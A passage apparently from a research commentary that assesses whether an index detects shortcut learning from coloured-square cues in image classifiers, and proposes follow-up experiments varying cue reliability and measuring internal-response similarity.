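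The index has not yet been shown to detect a shortcut. None of the five methods produced the warning pattern, and the first phase contained no coloured squares from which the networks could have learned the shortcut. Gu and Shi recommend further tests with random positions, fainter cues, larger networks and natural artefacts. An experiment in which earlier training does teach the shortcut would be at least as useful. Lee and colleagues varied the strength of the bias in both the first and second tasks, and a new experiment could do the same with coloured squares. Each new category would need its own identifying colour, and the colours would have to predict labels in the first phase to varying degrees. If the index works, relative reliance should rise as the colours become more reliable predictors in the first phase.

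Lee and colleagues also measured how similar a network's internal responses to colour images were to its responses to greyscale versions of the same images, for different levels of bias in the first task. The same measure, applied to images with and without the square, could show whether a network had stopped responding to the square or still responded to it without any benefit. Gu and Shi's table does not show which was true of the scratch baseline, whose accuracy hardly changed when they covered the square.
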